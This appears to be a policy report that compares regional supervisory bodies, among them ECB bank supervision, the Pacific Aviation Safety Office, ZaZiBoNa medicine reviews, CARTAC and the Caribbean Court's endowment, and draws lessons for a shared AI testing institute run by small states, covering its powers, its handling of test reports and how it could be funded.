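ABLV Bank was one of Latvia's largest banks and had many foreign customers. The ECB supervised its finances, while Latvia's regulator was responsible for checking whether it laundered money. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Customers rushed to withdraw deposits, and the bank could no longer obtain dollars.

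Within days, the Latvian regulator stopped the bank's payments on the ECB's instruction. On 23 February the ECB declared that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, a separate EU body that handles failing banks, then decided that a European rescue or restructuring was not in the public interest, which left both banks to be handled under national law.

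National law then produced two different results. In Latvia, ABLV's shareholders chose to liquidate the bank, and the regulator approved their plan in June. In Luxembourg, a court refused to order the subsidiary's liquidation and suspended its payments instead, ordering the winding-up only in 2019. ABLV also challenged the ECB's assessment, which was the most important finding about the bank, but the EU courts held that it was only a preparatory step with no binding force.

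The case also exposed a gap in supervision, since the body with the strongest powers was not responsible for policing money laundering, the problem that destroyed the bank. The EU has since set up a central anti-money-laundering authority, which plans to supervise selected high-risk firms directly from 2028.

For small states, the American role may matter more than the legal details, because it shows that control over something an institution needs can be more powerful than formal authority over it. The US Treasury had no authority to close a Latvian bank, but ABLV depended on dollars, and a Treasury proposal caused it to fail in ten days.

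### Whether central supervisors are stricter

The best evidence that central supervisors are less lenient than local ones comes from the United States, where state and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many state-licensed banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors were almost twice as likely to downgrade them. Because the schedule determined who inspected each bank and when, the difference is unlikely to be due to federal supervisors inspecting weaker banks.

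The four economists linked the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and partly to fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Banks failed more often where the gap between the two supervisors was wider.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records to study the ECB's arrival as a bank supervisor. It compares loans to the same company from banks under the ECB and banks under the national supervisor. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same borrower. National supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the ECB largely removed that bias.

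Central supervision also had drawbacks. The banks' risk models became less informative, which suggests that a distant supervisor had pushed them towards standard methods and away from local knowledge. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks outside the ECB's direct control. The tighter rules affected the banks' customers too, as companies that relied mostly on ECB-supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment.

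Both studies come from rich countries with strong courts and well-staffed supervisors, and neither tests whether a commission with ministry officials on its board would be equally strict. The West African assessment suggests it might not be. Distance from local interests seems to make a supervisor stricter, but a regional body gains that distance only if its members keep those interests out of its decisions.

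### Banks in the region, AI developers abroad

A bank supervisor has power over a bank because the bank needs a licence to operate and has offices, employees, customers and capital in the members' territory. An inspector can enter the building and read the files, and the bank cannot refuse without risking its business. A common banking law sets out what the bank must do.

Most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China. A Caribbean or West African institute could not send inspectors into their offices or make them hand over a model's weights. A joint ban on a product would threaten a developer far less than losing its licence threatens a bank, except in a market as large as the European Union's.

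The commission can supervise West African banks even though international and regional groups control most of them. It can inspect the local subsidiaries, which have their own licences and capital, and it takes part in joint meetings with the foreign authorities that supervise some of the parent companies. The company behind a chatbot that people use over the internet may have no local subsidiary to inspect.

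The parallel is much closer for the organisations that use AI. Hospitals, banks, insurers and welfare offices are in the members' territory, and governments already regulate or run them. Members could give a shared institute the power to stop a public hospital from using a diagnostic system that had failed a test, even if the institute had no power over the foreign company that made the system.

Even this would require governments to let an outside body overrule their own ministries. The West African commission has a treaty and three decades of experience, yet it has been reluctant to close insolvent state-owned banks. A new AI institute would have neither, and its members would lack the common interest that a shared currency creates. It would probably do better to start by running tests and publishing the results. Once members had seen it judge one another's purchases fairly, it could seek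 binding powers over a narrow group of systems, such as those used in hospitals.

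## Aviation and medicines: sharing the inspection while states keep the decision

Few regional bodies have a bank supervisor's power to close what they inspect. More often, states share the technical work and each keeps the final decision. A regional team inspects an airline or assesses a medicine, then writes a report recommending a decision, and the national authority grants or refuses the licence. This is operational assistance, Level 2 on ICAO's scale of delegation. The state remains legally responsible if the aircraft crashes or the medicine harms patients.

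A small state that shares inspections doesn't need a full set of its own specialists, but it still needs someone who can read the report and has the legal power to act on it. In both aviation and medicines, this follow-up by states has usually gone worse than the inspections.

### Inspectors on loan to the Cook Islands

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Port Vila, Vanuatu, lends inspectors to ten island states. Aviation safety requires separate specialists in airports, aircraft maintenance, flight operations, air traffic services and security, and a country with one small airline cannot keep them all busy.

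PASO's *Annual Report 2021* describes its work that year in the Cook Islands, which has about 17,000 people. Three local pilots examine all the others. Their own examiner ratings were due for renewal in April 2021, when pandemic restrictions had cut flights to two a week. PASO brought an examiner to the islands in March. In May, five of its inspectors spent eight days auditing airports, air traffic services and the domestic airline. One of them took a local inspector, Makea Pauka, through the audit of the main airport. Pauka then audited a second airport alone, while the PASO inspector advised remotely.

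The reports were ready within days, and Dennis Hoskin, the director of the national aviation authority, could sign the certificates. "The buck stops with me as Director," he said. Hoskin, who was about to retire, had spent 53 years in aviation, including time as an airport inspector and a consultant to ICAO, so he knew which audits to ask for and could recognize a bad result. Few small states have a director with that much experience.

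### Two decades of building the Pacific Aviation Safety Office

PASO dates from a treaty that Pacific governments signed in the mid-2000s. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) helped set it up, and the bank's own evaluation, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, found that the early management was weak and that some members wanted money handled better and more openly. PASO also relied on experienced staff from richer countries, and ADB expected that training Pacific islanders to replace them would take many years. ADB still saw an advantage in PASO over hiring another country's inspectors, because PASO also gave its members advice and administrative help in making improvements.

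Members normally paid PASO a fee for each service, so it earned little when they requested few services. By its own account, PASO was a very small organisation in 2013, with no clear strategy and too little revenue to sustain its work. In 2014, Dornan and Newton Cain counted it among the Pacific's pooling failures.

A World Bank project that ran from 2013 to 2022 paid for changes in management, new procedures, business plans and ways to put PASO's finances in order. The bank rated the outcome satisfactory and its own performance moderately satisfactory in its completion report, *Pacific Islands* (2023). It rated the monitoring of results only modest, which makes the outcome rating harder to trust. It also concluded that reforming an institution usually takes longer than the bank's typical five-year project.

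PASO did become much busier. It delivered 683 days of work to members in 2021, up from a previous record of 506, and most of this was remote because of the pandemic. But Australia had given A$2 million to make most services free to members that year. Members still used few of the free surveillance visits, which check an operator between certifications, and PASO delivered only about three-quarters of the days in its work plan. Two members received 32 of its 54 remote certifications, while three received none.

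PASO (2025) reported a lower total of 610 days for 2023, and PASO then reported 568 for 2024. If the counts are comparable, the reformed office is doing more than it did before the pandemic but has not repeated its record year.

PASO's legal position has improved much less. In September 2026 ICAO (2026) presented a plan for Pacific aviation to the region's aviation directors. ICAO judged that most of the island states were unlikely to sustain their own complete safety authority, and that a stronger PASO was "the most pragmatic pathway". But too few states had ratified the amended treaty that would support this role for it to enter into force. ICAO recorded signatures from Nauru and Tuvalu and set the end of 2027 as the target for ratification. It also said that PASO still needed a sustainable model for funding and staffing.

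National law is another obstacle. A 2019 ICAO study of the region found that most of the island states relied heavily on outside inspectors, although their laws did not let them delegate some of the work and often failed to protect the inspectors from being sued. PASO works around this through service agreements, under which a state hires it for particular jobs. ICAO thinks these agreements cannot replace the treaty, because without binding commitments each state moves at its own pace. PASO has yet to reach even Level 1 on ICAO's formal scale, although it has spent years carrying out audits that look like Level 2.

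It is also unclear how good PASO's own systems are. In an assessment that PASO dates to 2019 and ICAO to 2017, ICAO marked 139 questions as unsatisfactory. PASO said in 2021 that it had completed plans to correct the faults in three technical areas, but ICAO wrote in 2026 that it had received no report on what PASO had done about the recommendations. A new assessment is due in 2027.

ICAO also noticed that a shared body can have the same shortages as its members. PASO checks airports on behalf of states, so it needs to know when international airport standards change. But ICAO did not add PASO to the list of organisations it may invite to meetings until May 2025, and PASO has too little money and too few technical staff to attend many of them.

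### The same problems in Africa

Africa has six regional bodies for aviation safety. A draft report by Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025), *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan*, found that these bodies have problems much like PASO's. The report builds on a 2021 ICAO study. The three consultants work for a French civil aviation company, and the European Union paid for the project.

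| Body | Member states | What it does in practice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASSOA (East Africa) | 8 | Mostly advice, common rules and shared examinations | Members pay late, which delays its work |
| SASO (southern Africa) | 12 | Mostly advice, some help with certification | 40% from states, 60% from donors and others |
| BAGASOO (seven West African states) | 7 | Audits and certification work when a state asks | A passenger charge planned for 2012 never began |
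| ACSAC (West African monetary union) | 8 | Not yet operating, so a unit inside the union's commission does the work | Mainly the union's budget |
| ASSA-AC (Central Africa) | 6 | Rules, training and inspections when a state asks | Two of six states pay their contributions |
| AAMAC (mostly French-speaking Africa) | 18 | Oversight of air navigation only | Mainly the air navigation agency that it oversees |

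Each Central African state owes ASSA-AC €100,000, but the agency has recovered only 10 per cent of these contributions and received only half of a subsidy due from a regional tax. AAMAC's funding is more reliable, but it comes from ASECNA, the agency whose services AAMAC checks. ASECNA formally pays out of funds it owes its member states for training, so it is not quite paying its own inspector. AAMAC would still be in an awkward position if it had to write a damning report.

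SASO has only one expert in most of the fields it covers, so a single resignation can stop its work in a field. Its governing committee refused to let it recruit a lawyer and a computing specialist because of doubts about its finances. Several bodies borrow inspectors from their members, which is cheap, but Konzali and colleagues warn that national authorities may come to see the regional body as one more burden on the few experts they have. Under BAGASOO's founding agreement, a borrowed inspector counts as a BAGASOO official while working for it and may not take instructions from anyone else.

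Members have delegated little to the regional bodies. Most ask for help case by case, often without a written agreement on what the regional body will do and to what standard. Some treat it as a service centre to call when convenient. Governments help draft common rules but then do not put them into national law. In southern Africa, a state with a major role in the region's air transport has not aligned its rules with SASO's. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which belongs to more than one body, told the consultants that it intends to join whichever projects suit it.

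Aviation safety in Africa has improved over the past decade, and the consultants give the regional bodies part of the credit. But ICAO's programmes, donor support and national reforms took place in the same years, so nobody can say how much the regional bodies contributed. The consultants advise governments to repair the existing bodies before trying to merge them.

### How four regulators began to share medicine reviews

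Regulators assess medicines mostly by reading documents, so the work is easier to share than an aircraft inspection. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing applications together through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, which now covers southern Africa.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme works. A manufacturer sends the same application to at least two active member countries, pays each one's fee and agrees to a joint review. A coordinator assigns one country to assess the medicine and another to check that assessment, and the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the quality of both reports. Assessors from the member countries then discuss the product at a quarterly meeting. After about two rounds of questions to the manufacturer, they recommend that the countries register or reject it,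 but each country makes its own decision. The members take turns hosting and paying for the meetings.

By October 2019 the scheme had considered 289 products and reached an outcome for 203. It recommended 56 per cent of those and rejected 20 per cent, and the manufacturers withdrew the rest. The reviewers were clearly willing to reject products, but 95 per cent of the 289 were generics, copies of existing medicines that are usually easier to assess than new ones.

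| Year | Median months to a recommendation | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 3–12 |
| 2015 | 9 | 4–16 |
| 2016 | 9 | 5–24 |
| 2017 | 9 | 4–24 |
| 2018 | 18 | 5–40 |
| 2019 (to October) | 9 | 5–18 |

The scheme met its nine-month target in every year but one. The target did not cover the time a country spent on the application before the joint review or on its decision afterwards. Sithole and colleagues, who include staff of the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates the scheme, trace much of the delay to the national offices. Some sent the agreed questions to manufacturers late or not at all, and most tracked applications by hand.

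Drug companies were less impressed. Miletic, Adam and colleagues (2023) write in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* that none of the companies that answered an industry survey had received a joint report within the official time limit. The companies also found it hard to predict which countries would follow a recommendation.

### How often states acted on a shared review

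*Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 studies and documents on joint review. In one evaluation of ZaZiBoNa, 152 of 235 products, or 65 per cent, gained registration after the joint assessment. Some of the others may have failed the review, or their makers may have decided not to sell them, so the figure does not show how often governments ignored the advice. A recommendation cost only $2,768 to produce, but manufacturers still had to pay every country's fee.

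Joint review also remained a small part of the members' work. Even in Zimbabwe, a founding member, it supplied only 11 per cent of new registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* advised members to formally recognise ZaZiBoNa as a reference agency, one whose assessment allows a shorter national review.

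East Africa has a similar scheme. The median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while applications rose from 9 to 44 a year. But after a positive recommendation, national registration took a median of seven months, against a target of three. Medians can't strictly be added, but a typical medicine would have needed roughly 15 months in all, nearly half of it after the joint review. Niyibizi and colleagues attribute the registration delays to administrative bottlenecks, scarce resources and incomplete reliance on the joint findings.

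In the East African scheme's first years, only one product was registered by five authorities, and none by more, according to *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*. This was partly because some manufacturers did not apply in countries where they thought the market was too small. Zanzibar needs no separate application because it automatically recognises products registered in the rest of Tanzania.

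A copy of a successful scheme still needs people to run it. Six southern African countries set up a version of ZaZiBoNa for animal medicines and opened a pilot in 2022. The pilot stalled because the agencies had too few assessors and no money for meetings, and it has only recently resumed, according to *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa*.

### The Caribbean's fast reviews and slow buyers

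The Caribbean Regulatory System serves 15 states and territories with about 17 million people, and for its first years it had one full-time technical officer. It could manage with so few staff because it considers only medicines already approved by WHO or one of a list of regulators, including those of the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Cuba. The staff check that the product for the Caribbean is the same as the approved one, including its formula and factory, and review selected evidence, such as how well it keeps in a hot climate. They then recommend it to the member governments, which have 60 days to decide.

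In *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process*, Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020) measured how long this took. The median was 57.5 days for the ten products approved in 2017 and 148 days for the eleven approved in 2018. The full-time officer's post fell vacant in December 2017, and a part-timer did the work until a successor started in March. Applications also became harder to check that year, but the case still shows how much a regional service can depend on one person.

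The reviews were still fast by regional standards, but governments made little use of them. *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM* reported that the system had recommended more than 100 products since April 2017, but few national governments had bought them. A later survey, *Comparison of the Latin America Regulation Landscape and International Reference Health Authorities*, found that only Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago had adopted the system. Liberti and colleagues, one of whom worked for the system, had no data on what individual states did with its recommendations. They urged governments to adopt the laws and policies needed to turn a regional recommendation quickly into a national approval.

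Reliance can work well where a regulator has the staff and powers to use it. *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Africa's medicines authority inherited a backlog of 16,000 applications and cleared it with faster procedures, including reliance on trusted regulators. South Africa is far larger than a Caribbean island, and its own assessors could judge which foreign findings to accept. Some governments do not want to rely on other regulators. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* compared 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that seven accepted no form of reliance when approving new medicines.

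### The African Medicines Agency and the wait for ratification

The African Medicines Agency is meant to do for the continent what these schemes do for regions. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in 2019, and it came into force in November 2021. By December 2025, 31 of the Union's 55 members had approved it. The agency has a head office in Kigali, Rwanda, but was still hiring staff and testing a continental list of assessed medicines. Under one proposal, it would assess new and complex products, with regional groups such as ZaZiBoNa doing the technical work.

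Ratification has been slow partly because the treaty touches on sovereignty. Niyibizi and colleagues list sovereignty as an unsettled issue, along with fitting the agency into national laws and its members' unequal resources. A government with a strong regulator may wonder what it would gain, and one with a weak regulator may fear that others will make its decisions.

ZaZiBoNa avoided this wait. The heads of four regulators signed an agreement among themselves, and their assessors held the first joint session in October 2013. Health ministers endorsed the scheme a year later, when it already had results. All 16 countries in the region have since joined, nine as active members, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*. This quick start left the scheme with no legal power to accept a single application, collect a single fee or grant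 an approval. That seems a good trade-off for a new body, since ZaZiBoNa has been reviewing medicines during the years that PASO and the African Medicines Agency have spent waiting for parliaments.

### One test report, several national decisions

A shared AI institute could copy much of this. Suppose five health ministries are considering the same system for deciding which patients a clinic should see first. One country's testers would run the evaluation, a second country's would check it, and an outside institute would review the method. All five would discuss the draft, question the seller and agree on a common report. Each ministry would then decide whether to buy the system, limit its use or refuse it.

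These decisions could reasonably differ. Suppose the system misses 8 per cent of urgent cases among patients who describe their symptoms in the main regional language and 20 per cent among those who use a second language. It would miss about 9 per cent of urgent cases overall in a country where one patient in ten uses the second language, and nearly 18 per cent where eight in ten do. The first ministry might accept the system if nurses checked its advice, and the second should probably refuse. A single regional verdict would be wrong for one of them, so the report would have to give results for each language instead of one overall score.

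The main difference from medicines is that an AI company usually needs no approval to sell its product. A drug company cannot legally sell in most countries without registration, so it applies, pays and answers questions. The ministries would have to create the same pressure through their purchasing rules, for example by agreeing not to buy clinical AI systems without a shared report. This would not work for a chatbot that citizens use directly.

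AI products also change more easily than medicines. The Caribbean staff can compare a medicine's formula and factory with those of the approved version. An AI seller can replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or alter its safety filters without changing the product's name. The report would therefore have to identify the exact version and settings tested, and the purchase contract would have to require the seller to notify the ministry of any change, so that the ministry knows whether the test results apply to the product it is using.

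Delays like those in medicines would be much more damaging in AI evaluation, because many AI systems, unlike a generic drug, change within 15 months. The institute could save time by giving ministries draft results while it finished the report, and by retesting only what an update was likely to affect.

The institute would also need a rule about withdrawals. Manufacturers withdrew about a quarter of ZaZiBoNa's completed applications before a verdict. An AI seller that expected a bad report could do the same, then offer the system to a country outside the group or keep running it in hospitals that already had it. The institute could discourage this by announcing every withdrawal, even if it could not publish the results.

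### When a state cannot read or act on the report

A ministry where nobody understands the institute's report may approve whatever it recommends, or may leave it unread because approving anything feels risky. ZaZiBoNa makes weak regulators non-active members, which can take part but do not assess medicines until they have the laws and staff to do so. This protects the quality of the reviews, but by itself does little for the countries that most need help. A shared AI institute could also bring an official from each of these countries into the test team, as PASO did with Pauka, so that at least one person at home had seen how the testers reached their results.

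Other ministries may understand the report but have no power to act on it. A health ministry might learn that a system misses too many sick patients, then find that the contract does not allow it to switch the system off, or that a different ministry signed the contract. The Pacific states had this kind of problem for years because inspectors were available but the laws did not provide for them. Members of an AI scheme could avoid some of these problems by writing a right to test, suspend and cancel into new contracts before the first evaluation begins. For systems already in use, they might have to renegotiate or wait.

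There may also be nothing to replace the system. If a clinic has cut staff because software sorts its patients, switching the software off could be more dangerous than leaving it on with known faults. The report would be more useful to such a clinic if it included a less disruptive remedy, such as having a nurse check every patient in the group the software most often sorts wrongly.

A default rule could help states that do not act on the institute's recommendations. If a ministry did not reply within 60 days, the recommendation would take effect there, much as a West African bank licence follows the regional commission's opinion when a minister does not respond. Zanzibar's automatic recognition of Tanzanian medicines works in a similar way. But the weakest states might hand over their decisions without ever choosing to. The rule seems safest for recommendations that a ministry can easily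 reverse, such as delaying a purchase. Someone in the country should have to read the report and sign off before a ministry removes a system that patients or welfare claimants already depend on.

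## Who pays, and whether the money lasts

A shared AI institute would have to pay staff and buy compute every year, even when its members were short of money or disliked its findings. Most regional bodies rely on annual dues, which members often pay late. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific had a budget of $9.78 million for 2025. Ligaiula reported that when the commission published its annual report, members still owed it $3.29 million, including arrears from earlier years.

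CAFRAD, an African centre that trains civil servants, was in a much worse position. Its members owed it $5.26 million in June 2024 and paid off only about $164,000 of that over the next year, according to its *Executed Budget 2024 2025* (2025). CAFRAD's *Proposed Budget 2025 2026* (2025) still projects that 98.5 per cent of the centre's income will come from members' dues and arrears.

Other regional bodies depend less on dues and get most of their money from donors, an endowment, the users of their services or the firms they supervise.

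### Donors and the IMF's regional centres

The IMF runs regional centres that advise governments on budgets, taxes, statistics and bank supervision. The Caribbean centre, CARTAC, opened in Barbados in 2001 with three years of funding. By 2018 it had ten resident advisers serving 22 countries and territories. A small shared AI institute might work in roughly the same way.

CARTAC raises money in multi-year phases. The table uses figures from the Caribbean Development Bank's *Establishment of Caribbean Regional Technical Assistance Centre* (2018), a proposal for the bank to give CARTAC another $1 million.

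| Source | Received, 2011–16 | Share of money received | Agreed by May 2018 for 2017–22 | Share of planned budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | $45.5 million | 79% | $24.3 million | 35% |
| Member governments | $6.5 million | 11% | $12.0 million | 17% |
| IMF, in kind | $4.3 million | 8% | $4.4 million | 6% |
| Barbados as host, in kind | $1.0 million | 2% | $1.1 million | 2% |
| Not yet found | – | – | $27.8 million | 40% |

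Sixteen months into the new phase, CARTAC still had no source for two-fifths of its $69.5 million budget. Canada had given $20.1 million in the previous phase but had so far agreed to only $11.2 million for the new one. Australia, which had given $6.6 million, had not yet pledged anything. Donors tended to plan three years ahead, while the centre planned for five.

CARTAC cannot run a deficit under its charter, so it prepared to cut spending from an average of $12 million a year to $8 million, with fewer workshops and visiting experts. Its plans for later years ranged from $7 million to $10 million. Only the $10 million plan had enough money for newer work, such as preparing government finances for natural disasters. An AI institute in the same position would probably cut its newest tests first, although those might cover the most recent models.

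The members had agreed to raise their dues from about $350,000 each to $600,000 for the whole phase. Every member owed the same amount, so Montserrat, with fewer than 5,000 people, owed as much as Jamaica. By May 2018 Montserrat had paid $200,000, while Trinidad and Tobago, one of the largest economies in the group, had yet to pay. The smallest members could afford equal dues only because donors and the IMF covered most of the cost.

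The Pacific centre is smaller, with $39.7 million for July 2017 to April 2023, or about $6.8 million a year, to serve 16 countries. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, puts Australia's share at roughly a quarter. ADB's *Pacific Financial Technical Assistance Centre, 2023-2028* records another $1 million for the following phase.

Independent evaluators have mostly praised the Caribbean centre. In a report published by the IMF, reviewers in 2003 called its work "of the highest professional quality". They warned that building skills would take much longer than three years and recommended that all the donors continue. All four mid-term evaluations up to 2018, as summarised by the Caribbean Development Bank, found satisfied governments, new laws and better procedures. Evaluators of the 2008–10 phase wanted more help for poorer countries, and those of the next phase wanted the centre to measure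 conditions before starting work so that it could show what had changed.

These evaluations are better evidence of good service than of lasting results. Governments that pay about a tenth of the cost have little reason to complain, and the bank thought the centre could do more to show its impact. But the centre has lasted, and in its 2023 financial year it still gave in-person help to every member, while holding many training sessions online to save money, according to CARTAC's *Caribbean Regional Technical Assistance Centre Annual Report 2023*.

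CARTAC also had a parent organization, the IMF, that could help in a crisis. IMF headquarters agreed to cover some of CARTAC's costs temporarily in 2018. The IMF spent $382 million on advice and training worldwide in its 2025 financial year. A new AI institute would have no such parent unless its members placed it inside a development bank or similar body.

### The Caribbean court's endowment

The Caribbean Court of Justice, which opened in 2005, interprets the treaty of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) and is the final court of appeal for states that choose to use it. During planning, critics feared that governments would pay late or put pressure on judges whose salaries they controlled. According to the court's *CCJ Trust Fund*, the founders therefore set up a $100 million fund and intended its income to cover the court's expenses.

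The governments setting up the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) did not have $100 million to spare. Blake (2026) recounts in *Appreciating the CCJ* that the Caribbean Development Bank raised the money and lent it to them in proportion to their CARICOM dues. This turned a yearly political decision about funding into a debt. A finance minister can hold back dues from a court that has annoyed the government, but missing a loan payment could damage the country's relations with a bank it needs.

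Nine trustees run the fund. They come from bodies such as the University of the West Indies, the regional bar association and the Caribbean Congress of Labour. The treaty, reproduced in Belize's *Caribbean Court of Justice Trust Fund Act* (2011), forbids the fund to accept any gift without every member's consent. The Bahamas, which had not joined the court, gave $9.16 million over nine years on condition that the money would count as its contribution if it ever joined.

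The CCJ Trust Fund has not earned enough to preserve its capital. By the end of 2024 it had received $114.1 million in contributions, paid the court and its appointments commission $121.5 million, and had $77.1 million left, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026). It had earned an average of 5.9 per cent a year since 2005, compared with a long-term target of 8.9 per cent that the T&T Guardian reported about a decade ago. Annual returns ranged from a loss of 19.5 per cent in 2008 to a gain of 17.2 per cent in 2017.

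In 2024 the fund paid out $7.1 million and spent about $400,000 on administration. Together these came to almost 10 per cent of its opening balance, so it needed a return of that size to keep the balance from falling. It earned 11.8 per cent and grew slightly. If it earned its average return from now on and its spending stayed at $7.5 million a year, it would run out of money in about 16 years, or sooner if spending rose.

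An endowment needs capital of roughly *C*/(*r* − *g*), where *C* is the first year's cost, *r* the return and *g* the yearly growth in costs. With a return of 5.9 per cent and cost growth of 2 per cent, the court would need about $190 million, and an AI institute that spent $10 million in its first year would need about $256 million. If the institute's costs grew by 4 per cent a year, which seems quite possible for a body that buys compute and competes for AI specialists, it would need about $526 million.

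Under the treaty, the trustees must review the fund at least every two years, and members must add money in fixed proportions if it is inadequate. But the accounts record no payment from members after 2006. The duty to add money probably has little effect unless someone can enforce it, and a court that had to ask governments for another $100 million would again depend on their goodwill.

Even so, the endowment has protected the court's funding. If the court had relied on annual dues, its two largest funders, Trinidad and Tobago and Jamaica, could have stopped paying for final appeals that their own citizens could not bring to it. The two countries provided almost 57 per cent of the original capital, but they still send their final appeals to London. Only Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana and Saint Lucia use the court for final appeals, and together they provided less than 29 per cent. In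 July 2026, when the T&T Guardian asked whether Trinidad and Tobago would switch, its prime minister said "Not at this time".

The court is protected by its appointments process as well as its funding. An independent commission appoints its judges, and heads of government can reject the commission's choice of president but cannot propose someone else, as Blake notes. But the court still depends on its host country for its building. In 2010, when people feared that Trinidad and Tobago might abandon the court, a court official pointed out that the country had accepted responsibility for the premises when it won the right to host (Stabroek News, *Regional statesmen warn against potential TT abandonment of CCJ process*, 2010).

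Secure funding also removes a useful pressure on an institution to do work its members want. The Caribbean Court of Justice received only two new cases about the CARICOM treaty in 2024–25, against 27 new appeals and applications, and its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) says that states underuse this side of its work. Low demand does not cut the court's income, which is right because a court should be there when someone needs it. An AI institute with the same security could spend years on tests that no ministry wanted, so its members would need another way to make it respond to them.

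### Insurance that governments buy

After Hurricane Ivan caused losses of about twice Grenada's annual output in 2004, Caribbean governments asked the World Bank to help them insure themselves. The resulting Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, now called CCRIF, opened in 2007 with 16 member governments. A model estimates losses from measurements such as wind speed and rainfall, and the facility pays if the estimate passes an agreed level. This lets it pay within 14 days, without waiting for a damage inspection.

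Each government buys its own policy and pays a premium based on its risk and the amount of cover it wants. Pooling makes the cover cheaper because a storm rarely hits every member in the same year, so the group can hold smaller reserves than its members would need separately. The group can also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) as one large customer. Payouts are visible and sometimes very large. Haiti received about $7.8 million after its 2010 earthquake, roughly 20 times its annual premium, and Jamaica received about $92 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

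CCRIF's members have a good reason to keep paying, since a government without a policy gets no payout after a storm. But donors also gave much of the facility's early capital and have paid premiums for Haiti, the member least able to afford them. This support may weaken accountability less than grants for running costs would, because members still decide each year whether the service is worth buying.

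An AI institute could sell its members an annual package, which might include two tests of systems they chose, advice on contracts and early access to confidential results. It should charge in advance, because its specialists would need their salaries even in quiet months. The Pacific aviation office charged for each service and earned little when its members asked for few inspections. Members would also notice the benefit less than an insurance payout, because a good test may prevent a harm that nobody ever sees. A finance minister looking for savings could easily conclude that the institute had done nothing.

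### Fees that euro-area banks pay

The ECB charges banks for supervising them. By law, the fees must cover the cost of supervision and no more, and banks cannot avoid paying by choosing another supervisor. Total fees rose from about €300 million in 2015 to over €650 million in 2023. Large banks pay most of this because the ECB supervises them directly.

The ECB divides the bill between large and small banks. Within each group, it spreads 10 per cent fairly evenly as a minimum fee. It divides the other 90 per cent by size, giving equal weight to a bank's total assets and its risk exposure, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily. Suppose the large banks owe €600 million in all, and one of them has 2 per cent of the group's assets and 3 per cent of the group's risk exposure. That bank would pay 2.5 per cent of the €540 million divided by size, or €13.5 million, plus a minimum fee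 of roughly half a million.

This money is reliable because banks need their licences. Although banks pay for their own supervisor, this poses little threat to its independence, because a bank cannot reduce its fee by negotiating a more favourable report and has no vote on the ECB's budget. Credit-rating agencies have a much worse conflict of interest, because a company that wants a rating can choose which agency to pay.

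A supervisor funded by fees, unlike one funded by taxes or dues, can pass rising costs on to firms that have no choice but to pay, so someone else has to check its spending. In the euro area, the European Parliament and the EU's auditors examine how the ECB does its work, but a group of small states would have to create an equivalent check.

### Eight members and a $10 million budget

As an illustration, suppose eight states set up an AI institute that costs $10 million a year. Their national incomes add up to $100 billion, and the largest is 40 times the smallest. Companies sell AI services worth $100 million a year across the eight states, so a 10 per cent fee on those sales would pay for the institute.

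| Member | National income | Equal dues | Dues by national income | Fee on AI sales in its market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $1.25 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| B | $25 billion | $1.25 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| C | $15 billion | $1.25 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| D | $8 billion | $1.25 million | $0.8 million | $0.6 million |
| E | $5 billion | $1.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
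| F | $4 billion | $1.25 million | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| G | $2 billion | $1.25 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| H | $1 billion | $1.25 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

Equal dues would cost H 0.125 per cent of its national income, more than 50 times the share that Britain spends on its AI institute. H would almost certainly stay out, and G might too. If dues were proportional to national income, every member would pay the same 0.01 per cent, which seems fairer and would make joining much easier for small states. The fee on sales would cost governments nothing directly, but companies would probably pass much of it on to their customers, including those governments.

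Suppose state A stops paying because the institute has criticised a system that A's welfare ministry uses. If the fee on sales funds the institute, A does this by no longer collecting the fee or by keeping the money. The institute has a reserve of $5 million.

| | Equal dues | Dues by national income | Fee on AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income lost | $1.25 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
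| What would fill the gap | The other seven pay 14% more | The other seven pay 67% more | The fee rises from 10% to 20% |
| How long the reserve would fill it | 4 years | 15 months | 12 months |

Dues based on income are the fairest, but they also make the institute most dependent on one government. If A left, B's dues would rise from $2.5 million to about $4.2 million, and B might well leave too. A could get its way without stopping its payments, because the managers would know how much money the institute could lose in a dispute.

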